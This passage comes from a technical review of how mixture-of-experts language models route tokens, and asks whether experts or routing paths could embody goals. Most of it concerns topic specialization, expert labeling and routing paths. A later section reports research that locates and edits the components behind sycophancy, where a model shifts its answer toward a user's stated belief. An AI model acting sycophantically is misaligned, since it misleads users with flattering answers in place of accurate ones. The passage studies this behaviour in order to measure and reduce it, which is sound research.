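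Olson and colleagues add a case study of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a simulated laboratory. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into recurring features, and found one feature that was active on words such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt". They interpret it as a pattern of uncertainty and double-checking. The model sent these tokens most often to a small subset of experts. This observation was only qualitative, and although uncertainty resembles an attitude more than a topic does, it is not a rival goal, just as planning and checking are not.

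### A "standing committee" of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) that specialization by topic is much rarer than people think, because a few experts dominate regardless of subject. They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and grouped the questions into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged each expert's routing weight and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model runs per token.

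The study compared these lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts contain nine different experts in total, so their index is 7/9, or 0.78. Identical lists have an index of 1, while two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 average about 0.07. The study's averages were close to 0.87 in all three models, so in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two domains typically shared seven or all eight of their top experts.

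Wang, Xu and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts contribute equally and approaches 1 if very few contribute almost everything. The last column below shows 1 − k/N, the value if a layer with N experts always used the same k experts (six or eight) equally.

| Model | Experts run per token | Mean Jaccard index | Gini coefficient | Gini if the same few did everything |
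|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The researchers suggest that larger pools amplify the dominance of a few experts, but the last column rises in much the same way simply because eight is a smaller fraction of 128 than of 64. The table also suggests that OLMoE used almost the same eight experts per layer for every question. This is puzzling because OLMoE's developers trained it with load balancing and found that it used its experts fairly evenly on general web pages.

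The most likely explanation is that the study measured routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end in the same way, for example with "Answer:", whether the question is about enzymes or contracts. If these prompts did, the study compared the routing of the same token each time, just before the model had to produce a letter from A to D. The overlap would then be high whether routing depends on the current token or the predicted one, even if "enzyme" and "plaintiff", earlier in the prompts, had gone to entirely different experts. The figure of 0.87 is therefore probably too high as an estimate for whole texts, but finding out by how much would require the same calculation over all tokens.

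Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which don't share an exam format. They again found small groups of dominant experts, which accounted for 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight, depending on the layer. This counts against the idea that the concentration comes entirely from the exam format. But the dominant experts were mostly different. In the 14 layers for which the study lists both groups, only 8 of the 32 committee members from the exam questions recur on the web texts. Chance would produce about one, so a few experts seem to be generalists, but the committee's membership as a whole depends on what the model is reading.

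The committee's membership also depends on how many top experts per token the researchers use to define it. In OLMoE, only 39 percent of the original members remained when this number was six instead of eight, and fewer than 30 percent remained when it was 12 or 16.

A committee active in every subject fits the drive reading, since a model that tries to be honest has to be honest about chemistry as well as law. A generalist expert is thus a better candidate for a drive than a chemistry expert. But Wang, Xu and colleagues link committee members to tokens such as "the", "in", "Which" and "Suppose", which are also common in every subject. An expert that mainly receives these words could be a generalist without having any aim. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that such committees may reflect syntax that the test datasets share.

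### Similar questions with different routes

Averages over whole domains can hide how a model routes individual questions. In *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) mapped questions from a science benchmark with a separate embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The questions formed clear clusters, but on a corresponding map of their routing weights, questions from the same cluster lay far apart and mixed with questions from other clusters.

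This is compatible with a high overlap between domains. Individual questions can differ in their routing weights even if the same experts rank highest in each domain's average, and it is hard to judge the size of those differences from a flattened two-dimensional map. The evidence is also limited to a visual impression from one benchmark. In a training experiment, Li and colleagues adjusted the routers so that each question's weights moved closer to those of similar questions that the model had answered correctly. On MMLU, this raised DeepSeekMoE's accuracy from 46.2 to 56.8 percent, whereas ordinary router training raised it only to 49.3 percent. Sorting by the kind of task therefore seems useful, and standard training seems to miss much of that benefit.

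Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that even texts about the same problem can go to different experts. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the selections, then compared these sets using the Jaccard index. The overlap was about 60 percent both when two different models had solved the same question and when one model had solved two different questions. It was much higher when one model had solved the same question twice.

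The routing thus depended about as much on who wrote a solution as on which question it answered, presumably because of habits of wording, layout and reasoning. Still, an overlap of 60 percent is not low, since two sets of 40 experts with that index have 30 in common. All the texts were solutions to mathematics problems, so they may well share experts that poems or contracts would rarely use. The experiment is mainly evidence against finer claims, such as that geometry problems have their own experts.

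### From the prompt to the answer

Routing on a prompt may not show what a model is about to do. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, and three pairs of requests. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for a plain and a mathematical explanation of the same concept, and the third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. In every pair, the model used almost the same experts on both prompts. Once it began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not indicate which would happen.

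OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a more extreme case. In its later layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts, but their routing diverged as the model worked on its answer to the exam question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that this is because the model opens its reasoning with much the same words, such as "We need to", for very different requests, and the late layers may already be preparing this opening while the model reads. They saw no comparable effect in a model without this kind of structured reasoning. The explanation also fits the finding that OLMoE's later layers route largely by the predicted token.

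These results bear on the course test, which requires the selected component to govern a whole course of action. If one group of experts governed the model's handling of a request from reading it to answering it, the routing on the prompt should predict the routing on the answer. It didn't in these examples. But the examples are few, and a model could select a course of action while reading the prompt and store it in the hidden states without any visible change in which experts run.

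### How far "mostly token type and syntax" still holds

Context can affect which experts a token reaches, so OpenMoE's strongest claim, that context hardly matters, no longer holds in general. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in one about programming. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. They also shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts, and the routers' probabilities became less concentrated on a single expert, which would not have happened if routing depended only on a token's identity.

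OpenMoE's finding that routing depends on token identity has been attributed to insufficient training. This may be right, since the OpenMoE model with published checkpoints was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and OLMoE on about 5.1 trillion. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because Xue and colleagues found the same dependence in DeepSeekMoE. They also saw no significant differences between layers, and usually showed only the third MoE layer, whereas later studies found that depth matters a great deal.

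It is still fair to say that routing depends mostly on token type and syntax in early layers and in the models of 2024. Topic and context matter more in later layers and in models with many small experts. Both patterns have exceptions: one expert in OLMoE's first layer receives nearly all tokens from scientific papers, and the late layers of gpt-oss-20b route unrelated prompts alike. The effect of the number of experts is also hard to isolate, because models with many small experts tend to be newer and differ in their training data and methods.

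The priority test is the most relevant of the five tests for the drive reading. None of these studies varied the importance of an aim while keeping topic and wording the same, so they don't show whether routers would pass it. They do show that an experiment has to control for vocabulary, part of speech, word meaning, the writer's style and the next word, because routing varies with all of these. The word-sense experiment by Olson and colleagues comes closest to the right design because it held the word constant and varied one other thing.

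Sorting text by topic, even perfectly, would not sort it by the values at stake. Suppose two people ask which common medicines are dangerous in combination, and one has just mentioned a plan to poison a relative. The topic is the same, but only the request from the person with the plan sets helpfulness against the prevention of harm. Conversely, a restaurant review and a doctor's letter may both force the writer to choose between honesty and tact, but a router that separated food from medicine would send them to different experts.

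## What an expert does with its input

The tokens an expert receives can be a poor guide to its effect. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE receives variables, commands and punctuation from throughout mathematical documents, but the vectors it adds mostly make a closing brace more likely. A drive would have to appear in an expert's effects, because the outcome test depends on what a component steers toward, not on which tokens it receives.

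### From neurons to labels

Herbst and colleagues, who describe the brace-closing expert in detail, began with the neurons inside experts. They chose 58 concepts that software can mark in text, such as adjectives, loops in program code, tokens containing a digit, and fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples, and trained classifiers to recognize the examples from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In six MoE models, one well-chosen neuron often did nearly as well as 64. In six dense models, one neuron did much worse, which suggests that dense models spread a concept over more neurons.

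Some of this difference may come from the search for the best neuron. By the dimensions the study lists, OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons in its experts, while OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family, has about 350,000 in its feed-forward blocks. The study reports the best layer or expert for each concept, so a model with more candidates has an advantage. An expert's classifier also receives only tokens the router sent to that expert, and these may be easier to tell apart.

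The researchers then treated each expert as one unit and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, describe it. They ran the models on two million tokens of varied text, cut into 32-token snippets. A selected expert can still output almost nothing, so they ranked the snippets by the size of the expert's contribution, which is its routing weight times the length of its output vector. For each expert, Gemini received 20 of the 40 strongest snippets and the tokens that the expert promoted most, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. Gemini was then given the label and 20 other snippets, ten from the same top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer, and had to pick the ones that fit the label.

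The score for a label is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the chosen snippets that really belong to the expert, and R (recall) is the share of the expert's snippets that Gemini chose. Herbst and colleagues covered nearly 1,100 experts, in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu. Most labels scored above 0.8.

### Whether any label describes a value

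A reading of some 800 of these labels turns up none that describes a value, an aim or a disposition of the model. In OLMoE's layer 1, nearly all of them concern word endings and fragments of names. Later layers have experts for prepositions, line breaks, legal citations, chemical names and sports rosters. These labels come closest to what a drive reading would need:

| Expert | Label, shortened |
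|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 7, expert 20 | Words expressing purpose, intent or consequence |
| OLMoE, layer 9, expert 19 | Concepts of morality, ethics, religion and consciousness |
| OLMoE, layer 11, expert 60 | Signs of uncertainty or politeness in requests |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 0 | Predicts verbs of reaction, consequence or persistence |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 19 | Phrases of caution, restriction or prohibition |

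Each label describes a kind of wording. An expert that responds to moral vocabulary would presumably be as active on text defending cruelty as on text condemning it. One of the test sentences for expert 0 in layer 14 is about a man who is treated unfairly and decides to "retaliate", and another is about an enraged king. An expert that makes "retaliate" more likely in the first sentence is helping to continue a story, which doesn't make the model vengeful.

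The labels can also make an expert sound more purposeful than it is. One label for an expert in OLMoE's last layer referred to verbs of "achievement and overcoming". It scored only 0.18, because Gemini had based it on a few striking examples, such as "defeat" and "prevail", when the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull", "do" and "call". Even a good score doesn't guarantee that the label identifies the cause. A label about Asian and African names scored 0.88, but after looking more closely, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects recurring letter patterns such as "iy" and "awa", and promotes fragments that look similar.

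No values appear in the labels, but this is only weak evidence that the experts have none. Gemini was instructed to give a computational role, and a 32-token snippet is too short to show an expert steering a conversation. A tendency that appears only when someone asks for help with a crime could easily be missing from the 40 strongest snippets in a general collection of text.

### The trigger-and-target test

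Herbst and colleagues next tested whether a label predicts the expert's effect on new text. They picked ten experts at random from each of OLMoE's layers 4, 9 and 14. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 test cases from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case has a trigger, on which the expert should run, and a target, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked the 64 experts in the layer by how much each contributed directly to the target's logit.

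On prompts written for it, the expert in most cases ranked first or among the top eight by contribution. On control prompts, written for other experts in the same layer, the router didn't select it in 80 percent of cases. That figure is weak evidence, because only eight experts run on each token and an average expert therefore misses 87.5 percent of tokens anyway. A place among the top eight also shows little more than that the expert ran and helped. The better evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert on the prompts written for it, and that the expert often contributed more than any other. The labels therefore have some predictive value, at least for these 30 experts.

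The test measures each expert's direct contribution to one word. It doesn't vary the circumstances to see whether the expert would promote a different word when the usual one stopped leading to the same result. We would expect a fixed transformation to link "the" to "room" reliably, and the outcome test is meant to distinguish such transformations from steering.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing braces in LaTeX, often within one subject. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert departs from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000 clusters, the brace-closing expert scored 0.07 for the tokens it received and 0.35 for the tokens it promoted. Another expert, which scored 0.10 and 0.42, received mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into" but promoted terms from role-playing games, including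 "raid", "spell" and "dungeon".

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and the researchers take this as a sign that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Some of the increase is unavoidable, since merging clusters hides the differences between them. The contrast between what an expert receives and what it promotes doesn't have this problem, because both scores use the same clusters.

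### Unrelated jobs in one expert

By contrast, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that an expert typically specializes in a collection of unrelated things, which the paper calls superposed specialization. The term comes from the theory that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting several concepts share the same neurons, which works well when the concepts seldom occur together.

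To separate such overlapping concepts, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a hidden state x into a much longer list z, of which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from it:

z = TopK(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W<sub>enc</sub> and W<sub>dec</sub> and the bias terms b and c to make the rebuilt state x̂ as close as possible to x. For OLMoE, the list had 32,768 entries, called features, with 32 active for each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature tends to represent one recognizable pattern, such as the names of spices.

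Their first argument for superposed specialization is that it reduces interference. If an expert handled only closely related material, many of its operations would be needed on the same text and could interfere with one another. Spices and program code rarely appear together, so one expert can apply a separate transformation to each with little interference. An ordinary layer also has far fewer experts than there are fine-grained topics and constructions, so some of these must share an expert.

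The second argument is that load balancing over small batches, each dominated by one subject, spreads every subject across all the experts. This depends on batch size, however. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches hold four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, and OpenAI has not reported the size for gpt-oss.

For their main test, they estimated which 20 features best predict the selection of each expert. A language model wrote a short description of every feature, and an automatic procedure sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert served one coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If they fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy on average

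50 × (1 − (49/50)<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 16.6

clusters. The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both spices and the instructions that begin many C programs, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

An average of about 11 clusters is closer to chance than to the one cluster predicted for a single domain, but that prediction is strict. With 50 clusters for all of language, a broad field such as medicine might well occupy several. The chance benchmark of 16.6 also assumes clusters of equal size, and it would be lower if their sizes differed. The result shows that experts are not normally devoted to one narrow subject, but an expert's features may still have something in common.

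### Why the two studies disagree

Lasy and colleagues ran the earlier labeling method on their own test, alongside a method based on features and a simple list of the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert. The average F1 scores were:

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Strongest snippets (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
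| 100 most common tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |

A method that had usually scored above 0.8 did worse on OLMoE than a list of words. Much of the drop comes from the scoring. Herbst and colleagues gave the scorer equal numbers of matching and non-matching snippets, so accepting everything would have given a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't, so accepting everything would have given an F1 of only 0.26. A label that led the scorer to accept 90 percent of the right passages and 10 percent of the wrong ones would score 0.90 on the balanced test and 0.73 on the other. Lasy and colleagues also told their scorer to require a match in context, while the earlier instructions allowed a rough fit.

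The labels also depend on the choice of examples. Two million tokens make about 62,500 snippets, but Herbst and colleagues wrote and scored the labels using only the 40 with the largest contributions. An expert may be closing braces in those 40 and doing something else in thousands of others. When Lasy and colleagues tested the labels on a wider range of passages, the label from the older method was so narrow that it scored zero for 19 percent of OLMoE's experts.

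Herbst and colleagues explain what an expert adds when its contribution is largest, whereas Lasy and colleagues explain when the router selects it. An expert could respond to many unrelated inputs and still have one dominant effect, as the brace-closing expert seems to. It could also have several separate effects, each produced by neurons that are easy to interpret. The neuron results and the clusters are therefore compatible. The broader claim that a whole expert has one describable task looks doubtful, although the feature-based explanations are also far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages they picked out were wrong.

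An expert that responds to unrelated texts could still have a goal if it pushed each text toward the same outcome. For the expert that handles spices and C programs, this would have to be a result that it promotes in both recipes and code, and neither study identifies one.

### Neurons that belong to a subject

If an expert does several unrelated jobs, the next step is to look for those jobs in its neurons. Zhou and colleagues did this with the importance measure they also used to follow neurons through training. They collected 128 documents for each of nine kinds of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared both as text to generate and as multiple-choice questions, while code appeared only as text to generate. They split each collection in half and, in every layer, selected the most important 6.25 percent of neurons for each half. In OLMoE, that is 4,096 of the 65,536 neurons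 in a layer.

Across six models, the two halves of one collection shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons on average. Collections of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, and random sets would share about 6 percent. A subject therefore has a fairly stable set of important neurons, although some of them also serve other subjects. Task format also had a large effect. Multiple-choice and generated text on the same subject shared only about 35 percent, averaged over several selection sizes, so which neurons count as "medical" depends partly on the task format.

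Each of these sets spanned multiple experts, and most experts contained neurons from several subjects. About 28 to 40 percent of the selected neurons were important for only one kind of text. For each kind, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held more of these exclusive neurons than their size and overall use would predict. These experts made up 13 to 23 percent of the total and held 66 to 83 percent of the exclusive neurons. Experts rich in a subject's neurons also received a larger share of its tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

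This explains how earlier researchers could find topic preferences in routing without finding clean topic experts. The router sends medical passages to certain experts more often, but each of those experts also has neurons for other kinds of text. The same finding weakens the case for treating an expert as a drive. If even medicine isn't confined to one expert, there is little reason to expect a concern for honesty to be. A dense model's feed-forward blocks also contain neurons, so a drive made of neurons would not need experts or a router.

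### A drive made of many experts

A defender of the drive reading can drop the claim that each drive is a single expert. Perhaps a drive is a group of experts that tend to run together, or a path that tokens take through the layers. This is the best version of the reading because it allows one expert to be part of several drives, and a drive needn't be visible in any one expert.

Each layer allows so many combinations of experts that, for almost any behavior, some group will be more active than usual. Calling that group a drive adds nothing to the observation that the behavior occurred. The claim that a group is a drive becomes testable only if researchers fix the group in advance and predict what it will do in new situations, especially where another group promotes a different outcome. A group spread over 48 layers also has no single router controlling it, so 48 routers would have to select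 its experts in succession, and something in the hidden state would have to coordinate them.

There is more evidence for paths. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the token "bank" shared only 14 percent of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" in the first stage of routing, and 33 percent two stages later. This is only one pair of phrases, but it shows how far context can separate a token's paths. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that some paths mostly carry punctuation, and others carry personal names, time expressions or verbs such as "said" and "explained". This pattern appeared both with ordinary routing and with the paper's own method, in which neighboring layers share a router.

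Complete paths seldom repeat. In a network with 24 layers of 16 experts, *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* reports that ordinary routing has an entropy of 22.2 bits over about seven million tokens. If every token had taken a different path, the entropy would have been about 22.7 bits, so most complete paths probably carried only a token or two. Since a drive has to recur, anyone looking for drives among paths has to use shorter stretches or count only some of the experts.

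### What the router can and cannot read

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, take this approach and make the strongest case for paths as a unit of meaning. They start from the fact that a router responds to only a few directions in the hidden state, and split the state accordingly:

h = h<sup>vis</sup> + h<sup>blind</sup>

Every expert's score depends only on the visible part, h<sup>vis</sup>, and not on the blind part, h<sup>blind</sup>. For example, if the router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (2, 1, 5) splits into a visible part (2, 1, 0) and a blind part (0, 0, 5).

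Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models and trained classifiers to predict the highest-scoring expert from each part. Classifiers given the visible part predicted the current layer's expert about 99 percent of the time, as expected, but the next layer's expert only about 35 percent of the time. Classifiers given the blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that each layer turns material its own router can't read into the signal for the next router. The difference between the two parts is substantial, but the researchers go too far in describing the 35 percent as almost no information. The models have 32 to 128 experts per layer, so a random guess would usually be right less than 4 percent of the time.

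The information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. The researchers therefore recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that shared all nine experts. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. A third contained brand names, including Adidas and McDonald's. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 500 colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list or statement, separated hours from minutes, or marked a data type in Python code.

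To check that the visible part was responsible, Ye and colleagues sorted the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters, separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. In samples of ten tokens, groups from the visible part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state. At least 95 percent of the groups from each source passed an automatic interpretability check, but those from the blind part consisted almost entirely of one repeated word.

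The visible part has at most 32 dimensions in this model, and any slice that small would lose much of a token's identity, which may explain some of the variety in its groups. The paths also leave out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs in each layer. But the groups that join words across languages are hard to explain by spelling or vocabulary. They weaken the objection that routing follows the surface of the text too closely to reflect anything as abstract as an aim.

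### Whether a path can carry a goal

Ye and colleagues describe the paths as clustering tokens by "semantic function". A colon's function is the part it plays in a text, such as separating hours from minutes, whereas a goal is a result that a system steers toward. To sort colons correctly in three contexts, the model must distinguish their functions, but it doesn't have to promote any outcome. "Cholesterol" and "sugar" share a path because they are the same kind of thing, and a model could use that path equally well to recommend sugar or to warn against it.

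A path also runs in the wrong direction for a drive. It goes up through the layers at a single token and ends when the model has processed that token, whereas a course of action extends over many tokens, each with its own path. To pass the course test, a defender would have to find paths that recur while the model pursues one aim and are replaced by others when the aim changes. The tokens in between would include commas, articles and names, and there are good reasons for these to take quite different routes.

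Researchers could still apply the method to this question by collecting replies in several languages, some in which a model declines a request and some in which it complies, and matching the two sets for topic and wording. If certain stretches of path appeared whenever the model declined, whatever words it used, they would be far better candidates for a drive than any labeled expert. However, the stretches might merely reflect a decision that the hidden state already contained. This is a serious possibility because Ye and colleagues found that the best predictor of the next expert was the part of the state that the current router couldn't read.

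## What changes when experts are switched or edited

The best evidence for the drive reading comes from experiments that change a model's experts or routing and then check how the model behaves. Such experiments can show that a component affects a disposition, but it takes a further argument to show that the component has a goal. For example, a few edits might stop a model from flattering its users even if the edited parts had no goal of flattering them.

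### From an effect to a goal

If editing an expert changes a behavior, that does not show that the expert aims at the behavior, because the behavior may depend on the expert for some other reason. Suppose a waiter praises whatever wine his customers order. If he loses his hearing, the praise stops because he no longer knows what they ordered, even though his hearing was not the source of his wish to please them.

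A part can also carry information about an outcome without having it as a goal. A car's fuel gauge shows whether the driver has enough fuel to get home, but would give the same reading if the driver were going somewhere else.

Moral information in OLMoE seems to be readable from nearly every expert's output. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) bypassed the router, gave all 64 experts in each layer the same averaged hidden state, and trained a classifier on each expert's output to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The sentences came in pairs, such as one about a woman reporting her company's illegal dumping and one about her reporting its quarterly earnings. Of the 1,024 classifiers, 1,020 were right more than 75 percent of the time, and in the best layer every one exceeded 84 percent. These results don't show that the experts specialize in morality, because the hidden state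 already contained the information and nearly every expert passed some of it on.

The router responds somewhat differently to moral and neutral sentences, though it could be responding to their wording. Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that moral content does not affect routing, because no expert's average routing probability differed by more than 1.8 percentage points between the two sets. But with 64 experts, the average probability is only about 1.6 percent, so a difference of 1.8 points is large for a single expert. In one layer, 19 experts differed by more than half a point.

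### Locating sycophancy

Sycophancy is a more promising case because it is a disposition of the model, not just a subject it can recognize. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) defines it as changing an answer because of the user's stated belief, so a model that agrees with the user is not being sycophantic if it would have given the same answer anyway.

They took multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion, and wrote a matching version of each without the opinion. For each version, they measured how far the logit of the agreeing answer exceeded that of the other answer. The difference between the two versions is the belief push:

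Δ = s(with belief) − s(without belief)

For example, if the agreeing answer leads by 1.5 when the user has stated a belief and trails by 0.3 otherwise, the belief push is 1.8, which means that stating the belief multiplied the odds of the agreeing answer by about six. The aim of an edit is to bring the push to zero, since a negative value would mean that the model moves away from the user's opinion.

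To find the responsible components, Hassani and colleagues swapped activations (the numbers a component outputs) between the two versions of a question. A component is necessary for some of the push if inserting its output from the version without the belief reduces the push. It is sufficient for some of the push if inserting its output from the version with the belief creates a push where there was none. The researchers kept components that passed both tests more strongly than comparable controls and that could be altered without harming the model's other abilities.

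Hassani and colleagues searched OLMoE, IBM's Granite and Qwen1.5-MoE. All the blocks they selected were in the upper half of each network. In OLMoE, they identified six attention blocks, three MoE blocks, eight attention heads (the separate units within attention) and five of the 1,024 experts. Granite had six such experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE had none. They attribute the Qwen result to the model's always-active shared experts, which a comparison of routed experts can't detect.

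The agreeing answer was the first option in half the questions and the second in the other half, so a component that always favored the first option couldn't explain the push toward agreement. Together, the selected components favor whichever option matches the user's opinion. This flexibility is the study's strongest support for the drive reading, but it doesn't meet the outcome test because the experiments didn't check whether any single expert adapts in this way.

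### What the edits removed

To edit these components, Hassani and colleagues first estimated a belief direction d. They put the same answer into both versions of each question, subtracted the activations without the belief from those with it, and averaged the differences. The simplest edit subtracts a fixed amount of this direction from a component's output o, whatever that output is. The conditional edit removes an amount that depends on how much of the direction is present:

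o′ = o − c(o · d̂)d̂

where d̂ is the belief direction scaled to length 1 and c sets the strength. Suppose d̂ is (1, 0). At c = 1, the conditional edit changes an output of (3, 2) to (0, 2), and changes (0.1, 2) to (0, 2) as well. A fixed subtraction of 2 would give (1, 2) and (−1.9, 2), which leaves part of the belief signal in the first output and badly distorts the second, which had hardly any.

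In another method, a learned gate estimates how strongly to edit each component. The researchers also tried changing the routing with FARE, which *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (2026) presents for reducing stereotypes. They used it to shift the router's weights away from experts associated with the stated belief. The first figure in each table cell is the share of the belief push that the method removed. The figure in brackets is the model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, as a percentage of its score before the edit.

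| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed routing (FARE) | 39% (68%) | 23% (83%) | 41% (85%) |
| Fixed subtraction | 42% (72%) | 31% (65%) | 38% (75%) |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% (100%) | 87% (92%) | 60% (103%) |
| Learned gate | 90% (115%) | 63% (111%) | 32% (115%) |

The conditional methods removed up to 90 percent of the push with little or no loss in mathematics performance. Hassani and colleagues don't treat scores above 100 percent as better reasoning, since chance or the selection of settings could explain them.

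Other abilities declined more. On the MMLU exam, the models kept 80 to 86 percent of their original score after conditional subtraction, 82 to 89 percent with the learned gate, and 92 to 99 percent after fixed subtraction. Granite's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell to 66 percent of its original level after conditional subtraction but stayed at 96 percent with the gate. These edits only partly meet the redirection test, which requires changing the outcome while leaving skill intact.

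Telling the models to be objective increased the push by 29 percent in OLMoE, 8 percent in Qwen1.5-MoE and 24 percent in Granite. If the models were weighing objectivity against agreement by their stated importance, the instruction should have reduced the push. However, these models are fairly small and may just be bad at following such an instruction.

The main difficulty for the drive reading is that the belief direction may not represent a tendency to agree with the stated opinion. The answer was the same on both sides of the comparison, so the direction captures the presence of an opinion. Removing it may simply prevent the model from detecting that opinion. Some of the attention heads that the researchers identified fit this explanation, because they both detect the opinion in the prompt and carry its effect to the answer.

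Asking the edited model "What does the user believe?" could help separate the two possibilities. If it could still answer correctly but no longer adjusted its own answer to match the user's opinion, the edit would have removed something closer to a tendency to please. If it could not answer correctly, the edit would have removed the information that sycophancy depends on. Hassani and colleagues measured general abilities but not this one. They also edited the model only at the position where it chooses between two options, so the results don't show whether the same components would sustain sycophancy in a long conversation.

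### The choice of expert or the computation inside it

Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts run. Their best evidence comes from Qwen1.5-MoE, where conditional subtraction removed 87 percent of the model's push toward sycophancy even though the search had found no routed expert responsible for it.

The comparison with FARE is less convincing. Changing the routing removed about as much of the push as fixed subtraction did and reduced mathematics performance by a similar amount. In Granite it removed more than the learned gate, 41 percent compared with 32. Some of the difference in side effects may also come from which tokens each method changed. The researchers write that every edit applies only at the answer position and therefore cannot affect perplexity on ordinary text. But FARE raised perplexity markedly in OLMoE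 and Granite, so it apparently changed the processing of other tokens too, which gave it more opportunity to cause side effects.

The results also don't show that sycophancy is located in the experts. The conditional methods could edit attention as well, and the search selected more attention blocks than MoE blocks in all three models. The evidence supports a mixed account, in which attention carries the user's opinion to the point where the model answers, several kinds of component turn it into a preference, and the choice of experts has some influence. Dense models can be sycophantic too, and Hassani and colleagues cite research that traced sycophancy in those models to attention heads.

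Routing changes are also hard to interpret because they can affect competence directly. When Yoon and colleagues retrained a single router, the model's success at mathematics changed. A drop in sycophancy after rerouting could therefore mean the model has become worse at understanding what the user thinks.

Results on refusals are also mixed. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds that routing differences between harmful and harmless requests are concentrated in fewer experts in OLMoE than in Mixtral. Hassani and colleagues report that earlier work found that routing in aligned models follows the topic of a request more than whether the model will comply.

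### A document against the model's memory

The closest thing to a contest that researchers have linked to particular experts is a conflict between a model's stored knowledge and a document in the prompt. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The prompt tells the model to answer from a passage in which mission commander "Paul" is the first human to step onto the lunar surface, then asks who took the first steps on the moon in 1969. A model that follows the passage should answer "Paul", while one that relies on its training should answer "Neil Armstrong".

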